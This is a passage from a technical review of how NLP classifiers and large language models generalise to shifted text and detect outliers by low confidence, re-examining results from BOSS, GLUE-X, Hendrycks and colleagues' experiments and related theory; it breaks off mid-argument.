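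They chose the datasets by a fixed procedure. The ID dataset had to be large and varied, so that a model could learn the task and not just the habits of one source. They then measured how similar the candidate datasets were by turning every text into a list of numbers with a language model, averaging the lists within each dataset, and comparing the averages. Finally, they trained a model on the ID data, tested it on every candidate, and gave preference to the datasets with the largest drops, taking at most one from each type of source. For sentiment, the ID dataset was Amazon reviews and the model was T5-large, a transformer with about 740 million weights:

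| Test set | Text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC (two labels) | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to fool models | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | Reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb (two labels) | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

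The benchmark uses DynaSent, SemEval and SST. The scores on DSC and IMDb are not quite comparable with the others, because those two datasets have no neutral reviews, which makes the task easier.

The table also shows that similarity doesn't predict difficulty well. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp is, but accuracy on DynaSent is 42 points lower. DynaSent and Yelp are also very similar to each other, at 89.0. DynaSent is hard mainly because its creators looked for sentences that models get wrong, so the drop is weak evidence of how accurate a model would be on text from an ordinary new source.

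Picking the datasets with the largest drops also has a drawback. A drop can mean that the model transfers badly, that the new dataset is hard for any model, or that its annotators used the labels differently, for example by calling more texts neutral. Calderon and colleagues' target drop would help distinguish these explanations, since it compares the model with one trained on the new source, but Yuan and colleagues don't report it. In their tests of larger models, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo reached 77% on DynaSent after seeing a few Amazon examples, which shows that DynaSent's labels are fairly predictable. The evidence is weaker for ANLI, an adversarial set of sentence pairs on which none of their models passed 51%.

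### When the points do not follow one line

Yuan and colleagues also plotted ID scores against OOD scores, but they varied model size, training length, the number of training examples and the share of weights trained. Many of their points therefore represent models that had only partly learned a task. For sentiment, named entity recognition and most of the toxicity data, OOD scores rose linearly with ID scores, by less than one point for each ID point. In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first and then quickly. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happens because models first learn shortcuts that work only on the ID data and learn the task itself later.

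For inference between sentences, the OOD score first fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn to rely on cues such as how many words the two sentences share. Their plotted example, from MNLI to ANLI, is weak evidence because the OOD accuracies all lie between about 28% and 38%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

On one shift, models that did better on comments from the Civil Comments platform consistently did worse on AdvCivil, a set the team made by altering such comments until a classifier failed. Higher ID accuracy is thus a reasonable predictor of higher OOD accuracy for ordinary changes of source, but an unreliable one for text designed to defeat a model's shortcuts.

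### Model size, distillation and RoBERTa across more tasks

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the 2020 design to more tasks. They fine-tuned 19 pre-trained models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and tested them on 15 OOD datasets with the same labels. The best model, ELECTRA-large, had an average score across tasks of 89.2 on ID data and 74.6 on OOD data. People who had read instructions and a few ID examples averaged 87.1 on ID data and 80.1 on OOD data, although some of the human scores were still provisional.

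These averages combine very different results across tasks. ELECTRA-large scored 94.7% on new sentiment data, which included IMDb and Yelp. When judging whether new sentences were grammatical, it scored 37.9 on a correlation scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, though people scored only 59.0. A model's average gap therefore depends a good deal on which tasks are included.

The averages do allow a check on three of the 2020 conclusions:

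| Model | GLUE (ID) | New datasets (OOD) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.3 | 68.7 | 16.5 |
| BERT-large | 83.3 | 65.8 | 17.5 |
| BERT-base | 82.1 | 64.1 | 18.0 |
| DistilBERT | 80.2 | 61.9 | 18.3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues had found that larger models do not have smaller gaps. In these results, the largest model has a smaller gap than the smallest in all seven families with more than one size. But the difference is under 1 point in five of the seven, and part of it is expected from higher ID scores, since gaps shrink as ID scores rise (a straight line fitted to the 19 pairs of averages has a slope of about 1.2). Size matters less than the type of model. RoBERTa-base has about a third as many weights as BERT-large but scores higher on both kinds of data.

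DistilBERT, which is distilled from BERT-base, scores 1.9 points lower than BERT-base on ID data and 2.2 points lower on OOD data. The OOD drop is almost exactly what the line relating ID to OOD performance predicts, so DistilBERT is weaker in general rather than especially fragile on shifted text.

The comparison between RoBERTa and BERT gives a similar result. RoBERTa-large leads BERT-large by 4.6 points on ID data and by 5.8 on OOD data, where the line predicts a lead of about 5.5. The improvements in RoBERTa, whether in the quantity of text, its variety or the training settings, seem to have helped on familiar and new text alike. This weakens the 2020 suggestion that more varied pre-training text specifically improves robustness, at least on average across these tasks. As in Awadalla and colleagues' study, however, the line describes only pre-trained models.

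The relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores also varies by task. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, models with higher ID scores tended to have lower OOD scores. Yang and colleagues think a small test set may explain this.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra and colleagues changed the training labels instead of the text. They flipped 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the labels in SST-2 and IMDb, trained ten models from the 2020 test on the altered data, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled reviews from the same dataset. This tests resistance to wrong labels, which matters to a developer whose training reviews are carelessly labelled. It doesn't test OOD generalisation, which a developer needs when moving a classifier from film to restaurant reviews, and a model could have either property without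 the other.

The evidence that transformers are worse at resisting wrong labels is also shakier than it looks. In the table that groups models by category, flipping 30% of the labels lowers the transformers from 94.25% to 80.39% and the LSTMs from 86.25% to 82.93%. These numbers look like category averages, but each is the best score in its category at that level of noise. The 94.25% belongs to RoBERTa and the 80.39% to BERT Base, so the 14-point fall compares two different models. The two tables with scores for individual models disagree about what happened to the larger transformers at 30%:

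| Model, 30% of labels flipped | Table of maximum accuracies | Table behind the categories |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 80.39 | 80.39 |
| BERT Large | 87.97 | 72.47 |
| RoBERTa | 88.65 | 69.75 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 82.93 | 82.93 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 81.67 | 81.27 |

In the first table, BERT Large and RoBERTa are the most accurate of the ten models on noisy labels, although they lose about 6 points and the LSTMs lose only 3 or 4. In the second table, BERT Large and RoBERTa lose more than 20 points and are much less accurate than the LSTMs. Only BERT Base is less accurate than both LSTMs in both tables.

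Some of the scores may also reflect failed training runs. With two labels, flipping 70% of them is the same as swapping the labels' names and then flipping 30%, so the two conditions should be about equally hard. In the first table, RoBERTa scores 88.65% at one level and only 50.86% at the other, and the lower score is no better than guessing. It is fair to conclude from the paper that the LSTMs' accuracy was steadier under label noise, but not that either kind of model was more accurate.

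### Large language models with and without fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with larger, prompted models. The table gives the results for three of the five tasks, with accuracy for the first two and F1 for question answering. The prompts for the two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, included a few examples from the ID dataset.

| Task | Test set | Fine-tuned model | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
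|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (ID) | 90.9 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| | DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| | SemEval | 49.9 | 68.9 | 65.3 |
| | SST | 75.2 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| Inference | MNLI (ID) | 89.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| | ANLI | 36.2 | 50.9 | 49.5 |
| | ContractNLI | 37.1 | 55.3 | 49.6 |
| | WANLI | 63.3 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| Questions | SQuAD (ID) | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| | AdversarialQA | 51.2 | 57.6 | 50.8 |
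| | NewsQA | 63.8 | 54.8 | 50.4 |
| | SearchQA | 37.5 | 69.6 | 64.1 |

In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the fine-tuned models do better than the prompted large models on every ID dataset. On the 15 OOD datasets, text-davinci-003 does better than the fine-tuned models on nine, and gpt-3.5-turbo does better on seven. Both do worse than the fine-tuned models on all three datasets for recognising names. Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer prompted large models for OOD text, but the advantage is narrower than this advice implies.

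The choice of datasets also favours the prompted models. The benchmark gives preference to datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly, and people wrote or selected much of DynaSent, ANLI and AdversarialQA to make earlier models fail. Any model with different weaknesses would tend to do better on such data. A fair comparison would include datasets chosen without looking at either model's mistakes.

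Larger fine-tuned models narrow some of the gaps. A T5 model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on all of MNLI, scored 1.2 points higher than the smaller model on MNLI and 9.8 points higher on ANLI, but in sentiment it lost a point on SST. The prompted models date from 2022 and early 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores should not be used to judge current systems. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still presents the BOSS benchmark as a way to test how large language models generalise to new kinds of text.

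### What OOD means for a model trained on web text

OOD is usually defined relative to the task's labelled data. This definition still works for a large language model fine-tuned on film reviews, but a zero-shot model has no labelled data for the task, so no text is ID or OOD for it in this sense. In-context examples hardly solve this problem, because their source can make little difference to accuracy. With DynaSent examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 79.1% on DynaSent, only 1.9 points more than with Amazon examples.

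Researchers could instead define OOD by the pre-training data, but Yang and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose it. Even with full disclosure, researchers would have to decide what counts as familiar. A model may have read other restaurant reviews, the very review in the test, or that review together with its label. Learning from other reviews is ordinary, and one of the reasons for pre-training. If the model has read the test review with its label, that is the clearest form of test-set contamination, because the model can recall the answer. This can happen even if nobody copied the dataset into the pre-training text, since review websites usually print a star rating beside each review.

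Contamination can also make a model look more robust than it is. If a model has memorised part of an OOD test set, its OOD score rises and it moves above the line, just as it would if it generalised better. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their results for large models may reflect both memorisation and generalisation. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are OOD for every model in the study.

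Researchers can instead alter known text. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for large language models, includes 9,592 sentences based on SST-2, in which word substitutions (such as "doth" for "do") or paraphrases change the style but not the sentiment. The altered sentences are less likely than the originals to have been in the pre-training data. But Shakespearean English is common on the web, so the style may be familiar, and a model that has memorised the original sentence may still recognise its content. The test covers only changes of style, whereas moving from film reviews to tweets also changes topic, length and vocabulary.

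A stricter test uses text written after the model's pre-training data ends. Yuan and colleagues call this shift in time the only one that researchers can confirm for large language models. The model can't have memorized the test items unless they are copies of older text. They may still be familiar in other ways, because a restaurant review from next month will probably read much like one from last year. Such a test can show that a model handles new examples without having seen the answers. Testing a change of source also requires a kind of text that was rare in the pre-training data, which outsiders can't verify without access to that data.

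## Detecting outliers by low confidence: the 2017 and 2020 experiments

The tests described so far used new text to which the old labels still apply. When no label fits, as with the carburettor post, the system has to recognise the input as an outlier. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel used small models to test whether low confidence is enough to identify outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues ran a similar test on pre-trained transformers in 2020.

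### The 2017 experiments with small models

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested three kinds of text task and used no transformers. Their sentiment classifier averaged the word vectors of a film review and applied one linear layer to the average. Each vector was a list of 50 numbers that started at random values and was learned from the labelled reviews. For topic classification, they trained models on some of the subjects in a collection and used the rest as outliers. For part-of-speech tagging, which gives every word a grammatical label such as noun or verb, they trained an LSTM on the Wall Street Journal and scored single words from tweets and weblogs.

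| ID text | Outliers | AUROC (%) | Outliers as share of test inputs (%) | AUPR (%) | Mean confidence on outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 11 | 60 | 62 |
| IMDb film reviews | Short professional film reviews | 94 | 28 | 80 | 63 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75 | 16 | 45 | 65 |
| 6 Reuters news subjects | 2 other subjects | 92 | 4.5 | 56 | 72 |
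| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other subjects | 95 | 7.2 | 60 | 47 |
| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 80 | 7.7 | 41 | 81 |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 61 | 14 | 30 | 93 |

The AUPR here treats outliers as the positive class, so a detector that guesses would score about the same as the share of outliers.

The topic experiments most resemble the carburettor post problem, because the correct label is missing from the classifier's list. Confidence worked well on the Reuters news stories and much less well on the newsgroups, where the outlier had the higher confidence in a quarter of all pairs. The newsgroups may be harder because some cover related subjects, so a post from an unseen group can look like a typical post from a familiar one. The number of labels doesn't explain the difference, since the newsgroup classifier had 15 and the two Reuters classifiers had 6 and 40.

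The review results are harder to judge. A product review is still favourable or unfavourable, so the sentiment classifier's labels fit it, and it is not an outlier by Zhou and colleagues' definition. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't report how accurately the classifier labelled these reviews. If it labelled most of them correctly, an AUROC of 95% would mean the system could easily reject many correct answers.

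Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the weblogs' AUROC of 61% to a style closer to newswire than that of tweets. But weblogs contain nouns and verbs too, and if the tagger labels them correctly, high confidence is justified.

The last column shows that confidence means little by itself. On unseen Reuters subjects, the classifier with six labels had a mean confidence of 72%, although none of its answers could be right. Its AUROC was still 92%, because it was usually more confident on familiar subjects. Despite this good ranking, the AUPR, which averages precision across the possible thresholds, was only 56%, because familiar stories outnumbered the outliers by about 21 to 1.

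### The 2020 experiment with transformers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained eleven models to classify the short film reviews in SST-2 as favourable or unfavourable. They recorded each model's confidence on SST-2 test reviews and on text from five other datasets, and used the negative of that confidence as the outlier score. The outliers were:

- posts from 20 Newsgroups, on subjects such as computer hardware, motorcycles and space;
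- image captions from Multi30K;
- English sentences from WMT16, a translation dataset;
- sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI, two datasets for inference between sentences, with the two sentences of each pair joined into one text.

The SST-2 training data included none of this text. The table gives each model's means over the five outlier sets and its highest FAR95 on any single set.

| Model | Mean AUROC (%) | Mean FAR95 (%) | Highest FAR95 (%) |
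|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.2 | 88.4 | 100 |
| Averaged word2vec | 51.8 | 86.2 | 100 |
| Averaged GloVe | 64.5 | 76.9 | 100 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 49.3 | 92.2 | 94 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 60.4 | 85.4 | 90 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 69.5 | 66.9 | 75 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 72.5 | 63.1 | 71 |
| DistilBERT | 83.1 | 42.5 | 56 |
| BERT Base | 88.1 | 33.0 | 48 |
| BERT Large | 88.4 | 30.5 | 44 |
| RoBERTa | 88.7 | 43.0 | 65 |

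All four transformers have better means than all seven older models, and better AUROC on each outlier set. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but as in the accuracy tests, the experiment can't separate the effect of pre-training from that of the architecture.

More accurate classifiers were not always better at detecting outliers. The word2vec LSTM labels 87.5% of SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with 84.8% for the GloVe ConvNet, but the LSTM detects outliers no better than guessing, while the ConvNet has an AUROC of 72.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that higher accuracy doesn't reliably improve detection in image models either, so the transformers' higher accuracy was no strong reason to expect them to detect outliers well.

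DistilBERT does worse than BERT Base on all five outlier sets by both measures. Its deficit is clearer here than in the accuracy tests, where it did better than BERT Base on most shifts between types of restaurant. BERT Large is only slightly better than BERT Base, by 0.3 points on AUROC and 2.5 on FAR95. The paper gives a single figure for each model and outlier set, with no range over repeated training runs, so differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better.

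### How often the older models were worse than chance

The paper's abstract describes many previous models as "frequently worse than chance" at detecting outliers. Seven older models and five outlier sets give 35 results on each measure. Six of the 35 are worse than chance on FAR95, where guessing gives 95%, and six, though not quite the same six, are worse than chance on AUROC, where guessing gives 50%. The paper's results section uses "sometimes", which is more accurate than "frequently".

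Three of the six failures on FAR95 and four of the six on AUROC involve 20 Newsgroups. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the older models' false alarm rates on these posts are approximately 100%, but this is true only of the bag-of-words model and the two averaging models. The LSTMs have rates of 94% and 90%, and the ConvNets have rates of 61% and 71%.

A fairer summary is that several older models are close to chance. In 13 of the 35 results, catching 95% of the outliers means flagging at least 90% of the film reviews, which makes the detector useless even if it does better than guessing.

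The bag of words has an AUROC of only 17% on 20 Newsgroups, so in 83% of pairs it is more confident about the newsgroup post than about the film review. Reversing the score, so that high confidence marks an outlier, would raise this AUROC to 83% but lower the same model's AUROC on Multi30K from 77% to 23%. A developer therefore can't choose the right direction without knowing which outliers will arrive.

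### Why AUROC and FAR95 disagree about RoBERTa

RoBERTa has the highest mean AUROC of the four transformers and the worst mean FAR95, although its lead on AUROC is 0.3 points and it trails DistilBERT on FAR95 by only half a point. The results for each outlier set show a much sharper disagreement. Each cell gives the AUROC first and then the FAR95:

| Outliers | DistilBERT | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
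|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82, 39 | 83, 35 | 87, 29 | 90, 22 |
| Multi30K | 86, 37 | 93, 22 | 91, 23 | 89, 61 |
| RTE | 83, 43 | 89, 32 | 89, 29 | 90, 36 |
| SNLI | 86, 38 | 92, 28 | 90, 28 | 92, 29 |
| WMT16 | 80, 56 | 85, 48 | 85, 44 | 83, 65 |

RoBERTa has a higher AUROC than DistilBERT on every set, but it raises many more false alarms on Multi30K and WMT16, enough to cancel its advantage on the other three sets.

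A detector can rank more pairs correctly than another and still raise more false alarms. Suppose, for example, that two detectors each receive 100 film reviews and 100 captions. Detector A has lower confidence on 80 of the captions than on any review, but higher confidence on the other 20 than on 60 of the reviews. Detector B has lower confidence on 60 of the captions than on any review, and higher confidence on the other 40 than on 35 of the reviews.

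For detector A, the 80 easy captions give 80 × 100 correctly ordered pairs and the 20 difficult ones give 20 × 40, a total of 8,800 out of 10,000 pairs, or an AUROC of 88%. Detector B orders 60 × 100 + 40 × 65 = 8,600 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 86%. To catch 95 captions, each detector has to flag some of the difficult ones, along with every review on which it is less confident than on those captions. Detector A therefore flags 60 reviews and detector B flags 35.

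These figures are close to the real ones for RoBERTa and DistilBERT on Multi30K. RoBERTa's FAR95 of 61% means that it is more confident on the 5% of captions it classifies most confidently than on 61% of the film reviews. DistilBERT's FAR95 is 37%. RoBERTa makes fewer ordering mistakes in total, but it is much too confident on a small share of captions.

The two low results also weaken the paper's claim that pre-trained transformers are "consistently best" on FAR95. On Multi30K, averaged GloVe vectors have a FAR95 of 52%, better than RoBERTa's 61%, and on WMT16 the GloVe ConvNet's 63% is slightly better than RoBERTa's 65%. The other three transformers beat every older model on every set. A model that generalises better does not necessarily detect outliers better: RoBERTa scored higher than BERT Large on all 22 shifts in the accuracy tests, but its mean FAR95 is 12.5 points worse.

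Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use simulated outlier scores to show how large such disagreements can be. One simulated detector has an AUROC above 95% but separates outliers from ID inputs poorly, and among the standard measures only the share of missed outliers at a fixed threshold shows this. Another has very different error rates depending on whether the threshold is set to catch a fixed share of outliers or to accept a fixed share of ID inputs. They conclude that reporting only one of these rates can mislead. The 2020 experiment reports only the false-alarm rate on ID inputs.

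### What the error rates would mean in use

Hendrycks and Gimpel rate an AUROC between 80% and 90% as "good" on a rough scale that they call debatable. BERT Large is within this range and has the lowest mean FAR95 in the experiment, but when it catches 95% of the outliers, it also flags about three in ten film reviews. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs were outliers, it would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 3,020 reviews, so roughly 3% of its flags would be correct.

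Even this is optimistic, because the mean FAR95 uses a different threshold for each outlier set, and a working system has only one. To catch at least 95% of the outliers from each of the five sets, a developer would need the threshold for the most difficult set, which is WMT16 for all four models. The false alarm rate would then be 44% for BERT Large, 48% for BERT Base, 56% for DistilBERT and 65% for RoBERTa.

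A developer could instead limit the false alarms and accept that some outliers will pass. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) measured this for RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, in an experiment much like the 2020 one. The model was fine-tuned on SST-2 and tested on the same five outlier sets plus the TREC question set, and the results were averaged over five training runs. The AUROC for confidence was 88.1%, close to the 88.7% of the larger model in 2020. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of film reviews, 70.0% of outliers also passed. The paper calls this figure "FAR95", and because it is the share of outliers that pass, it can't be compared with the 43.0% in the 2020 table.

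The share of outliers missed can vary greatly between kinds of outlier. In an image classification experiment, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fixed a threshold that flagged 5% of ID images. At that threshold, a confidence-based detector missed 4.3% of the outliers from one dataset and 50.9% of those from another. A developer who had tested it only on the first dataset would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

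### Word-averaging models in 2017 and 2020

A classifier that averages word vectors detected outliers very well in 2017 and poorly in 2020. The two experiments differ in several ways. The average text lengths below are from Chen and colleagues.

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| ID text | IMDb reviews, about 230 words | SST-2 reviews, about 19 words |
| Outliers | Product reviews and short film reviews | Newsgroup posts, captions, translation data, sentence pairs |
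| Length of outliers | Much shorter than ID text | From slightly shorter to 15 times as long |
| Do the labels fit the outliers? | Yes | Mostly not |
| Word vectors | Learned from the labelled reviews | word2vec or GloVe |
| AUROC (%) | 94 | 51.8 (word2vec), 64.5 (GloVe) |

The contrast is more surprising because the 2017 classifier did far better on what seems the harder task, detecting product reviews. A product review shares its purpose and much of its vocabulary with a film review, so it should be harder to distinguish from one than an image caption is.

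A difference in method could account for a few points. In their general procedure, Hendrycks and Gimpel count only correctly classified test inputs as ID, although their account of the IMDb experiment refers to all the test reviews. Leaving out misclassified reviews would raise the AUROC, because classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. But the classifier mislabelled only 11.9% of the test reviews. Even if it couldn't distinguish those reviews from outliers at all, including them would give an AUROC of 0.881 × 94 + 0.119 × 50, or about 89%, which is still much higher than any averaging model's mean AUROC in 2020.

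Text length is a more promising explanation. The next table sorts the 2020 outlier sets by average length and gives the AUROC of the three simplest models:

| Outliers | Average length | Bag of words | Averaged word2vec | Averaged GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K | 13 | 77 | 75 | 80 |
| SNLI | 21 | 56 | 58 | 71 |
| WMT16 | 22 | 58 | 60 | 69 |
| RTE | 48 | 63 | 47 | 72 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 289 | 17 | 19 | 30 |

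All three do best on the shortest outliers and worst on the longest. Text length can explain this for a bag of words that adds up a weight for each word. A long text contributes more weights, so their sum can move further from zero, and the classifier becomes more confident even if none of the words expresses an opinion. In 2017 the ID reviews were the longer texts, so the same effect would have helped detection. But averaging removes this effect because it divides the sum by the number of words. Something else must make the averaging models confident on long newsgroup posts, and five outlier sets that also differ in subject and style are too few to identify it.

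The source of the word vectors may also matter. The 2017 classifier learned its vectors from film reviews alone, so it would have learned little about words that are rare in them, such as the names of camera parts. If the vectors for such words are near zero, they bring the average closer to zero and lower the confidence. GloVe and word2vec supply a trained vector for nearly every common word, and the classifier may treat that vector as a sign of sentiment. This is also an inference, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the bag of words in the 2020 experiment uses neither set of vectors and still detects outliers badly.

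There is better evidence that SST-2 itself is a difficult dataset for this score. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) trained a GRU, a network that reads words in order much as an LSTM does, on each of three ID datasets and scored the same ten outlier sets by confidence. The mean AUROC was 82.7% with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data and 82.1% with TREC questions, but only 61.6% with SST film reviews. With IMDb reviews as the outliers, the SST classifier's AUROC was 54.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had obtained 94% in nearly the reverse setup, with IMDb as the ID data and short professional film reviews as the outliers, although they used a different model.

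Transformers show the same pattern less strongly. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on IMDb and tested it on the same six outlier sets as the SST-2 version. The AUROC for confidence was 96.4%, compared with 88.1% for SST-2. When the threshold accepted 95% of reviews, 22.4% of outliers also passed, compared with 70.0% for SST-2. Both classifiers had the same task, two labels and the same outlier sets, so neither the number of labels nor the kind of outlier can explain the difference. Possible explanations include the length of the reviews and the amount of training data, which was 23,000 labelled reviews for IMDb and 6,920 for SST-2.

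Confidence can still detect outliers when the ID text is short. TREC questions average only 10 words, yet RoBERTa-base trained on them has an AUROC of 94.3%. Perhaps the first few words of a question usually make its type clear, while a 19-word film review often leaves its verdict in doubt. An ambiguous review gets low confidence whatever its source, so the detector can easily misclassify it as an outlier. Testing this would require training one model on IMDb reviews cut to various lengths, with the number of reviews and the outlier sets held constant. None of these four papers includes such an experiment.

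### Limits of the 2020 design

The 2020 detection results all come from classifiers trained on SST-2. Experiments with other ID datasets suggest that this choice probably made every model look worse than training on longer reviews would have. It may also have widened the gap between transformers and older models. RoBERTa-base lost about 8 points when Chen and colleagues replaced IMDb with SST-2, while the GRU lost about 21 when SST replaced 20 Newsgroups or TREC. These comparisons involve different datasets, so they don't measure the size of the effect.

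A classifier with two labels is also an unusual case, because its confidence is low only when it gives both labels similar probabilities. A classifier with 20 topics can split the probability between two of them or spread it across all 20. The 2020 experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would compare on a task with many labels, where a new input is most likely to belong to a category that the developer left out.

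All five outlier sets come from tasks unrelated to film reviews. Zhou and colleagues classify such tests as semantic shift because the outliers' labels are not among the classifier's, but a caption also differs from a film review in genre, vocabulary and often length. Any of these differences could lower the classifier's confidence. The held-out newsgroups in the 2017 experiment are a purer test of unseen labels, since only the subject changes, and the 2020 experiment has no equivalent.

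The experiment also doesn't measure how detection affects text that the classifier should keep. The same paper reports that RoBERTa trained on SST-2 labels 92.8% of IMDb reviews correctly. A threshold that catches 95% of the WMT16 sentences rejects 65% of reviews like those RoBERTa was trained on. The paper doesn't report the model's confidence on the IMDb reviews, so it is unknown how many of the correctly labelled ones this threshold would reject. The experiment therefore can't establish whether one model can, at the same threshold, detect outliers and keep the unfamiliar reviews it labels correctly.

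## Why some shifts lower confidence and others do not

The 2020 detection experiment did not establish which differences between texts lower a classifier's confidence. To address this question, Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide a text's features into two sets. Semantic features, such as words of praise, are relevant to the label, while background features, such as formality, are not. They use this division to predict when confidence can work as an outlier score.

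### What an ideal classifier's confidence depends on

An ideal classifier gives each label its true probability under the distribution that produced the training data. Write s for a text's semantic features, b for its background features and y for the label. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | s, b) = p(b | s, y) p(s, y) / [p(b | s) p(s)].

If b carries no information about the label beyond what s already gives, then p(b | s, y) = p(b | s). These terms cancel, which leaves

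p(y | s, b) = p(s, y) / p(s) = p(y | s).

The background features have dropped out, so the ideal classifier's confidence can't register a background shift, however large.

The condition requires a little more than b and y being unrelated overall. Suppose sarcastic film reviews are favourable as often as unfavourable. Sarcasm alone then doesn't predict the label, but it reverses the meaning of "brilliant", so an ideal classifier would have to take it into account. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a text into two separate sets of features is a simplification.

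A small example shows how confidence and probability can come apart. Let each text be a point (s, b) with one semantic and one background feature. Favourable reviews follow a normal distribution around (1, 0) and unfavourable ones around (−1, 0). Both classes are equally common, and both features have variance 1 and no correlation (an identity covariance matrix). The logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' densities is

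½[(s + 1)² + b²] − ½[(s − 1)² + b²] = 2s,

so the probability of "favourable" is 1 / (1 + exp(−2s)), and b has no effect on it. The table compares four points.

| Point (s, b) | Confidence | Density relative to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1 |
| (1, 100) | 0.88 | about 10⁻²¹⁷¹ |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| (5, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |

The point (1, 100) is almost impossible under the training distribution, yet the classifier is exactly as confident there as at the centre of the favourable reviews. The point (0, 0) is the most probable in the distribution, but confidence is lowest there because the two labels are equally likely. If texts from an unseen class fell at (0, 0), low confidence would detect them even though low density would not.

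The last row shows that semantic shift doesn't always lower confidence either. Moving from (1, 0) to (5, 0) changes only the semantic feature, and confidence rises because the point is now further from the boundary between the labels. An unseen class produces low confidence only if its texts fall near that boundary.

### Confidence far from the training data

Normal distributions have some density everywhere, so the ideal probabilities in the example are defined at every point. Labelled text has gaps, and no film review resembles the carburettor post. The probabilities the network gives the post therefore depend on how it extrapolates, because the training data don't determine what they should be.

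A small training error can have a large effect far from the training data. Suppose the fitted classifier gives a little weight to the background feature, so that the gap between its logits is 2s + 0.05b instead of 2s. For most training texts, b lies between −2 and 2, so the extra term changes the gap by at most 0.1, too little to make much difference in an ordinary test. But at (1, 100) the gap is 7 and the confidence is 0.999. At (1, −100) the gap is −3, so the classifier gives the opposite label with a confidence of 0.95. Both confidences are higher than at (1, 0), where the gap is 2 and the confidence is 0.88.

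Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on every logit changes at a constant rate, so for almost every starting input the gap between the highest logit and the others grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax only delays this.

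They tested the result by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three other image datasets. One of their remedies, ACET, trains the network to have low confidence on noise and on images close to noise. It raised the required factor for three of the four networks, in one case to 3 × 10¹⁵, but all four could still produce high confidence.

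The theorem doesn't apply directly to text classifiers. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a text is a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up. BERT and RoBERTa also rescale their activations at every layer and don't compute piecewise linear functions. But a bounded input range doesn't guarantee low confidence. When Hein and colleagues moved the scaled noise images back into the valid range of pixel values, the normally trained networks still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%.

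### Why low confidence detects outliers at all

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that confidence detects outliers with an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks, although the arguments above might suggest it would do no better than guessing. They attribute this success to two properties of trained networks.

One factor is the arrangement of the labels in the output layer. This layer receives a vector z that represents the input and has a vector of weights for each label. A label's logit is high when z has a large magnitude and points in the same direction as that label's weights. Pearce and colleagues found that training makes the labels' weight vectors roughly equal in length and spreads their directions almost evenly, which leaves wide zones between the labels where confidence is low. To test whether the arrangement matters,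 they fixed the output weights of a small digit classifier in various positions and trained the rest of the network. All versions reached about 99.5% accuracy, but outlier detection was good only when the weights were evenly spread or learned in training.

The other property is that the network acts as a filter. Training favours features that distinguish the labels from one another and tends to discard everything else. An outlier usually has few of those features, which makes z short, or has them in unusual combinations, which makes z point between labels. Pearce and colleagues combine these effects in a simplified formula for K labels:

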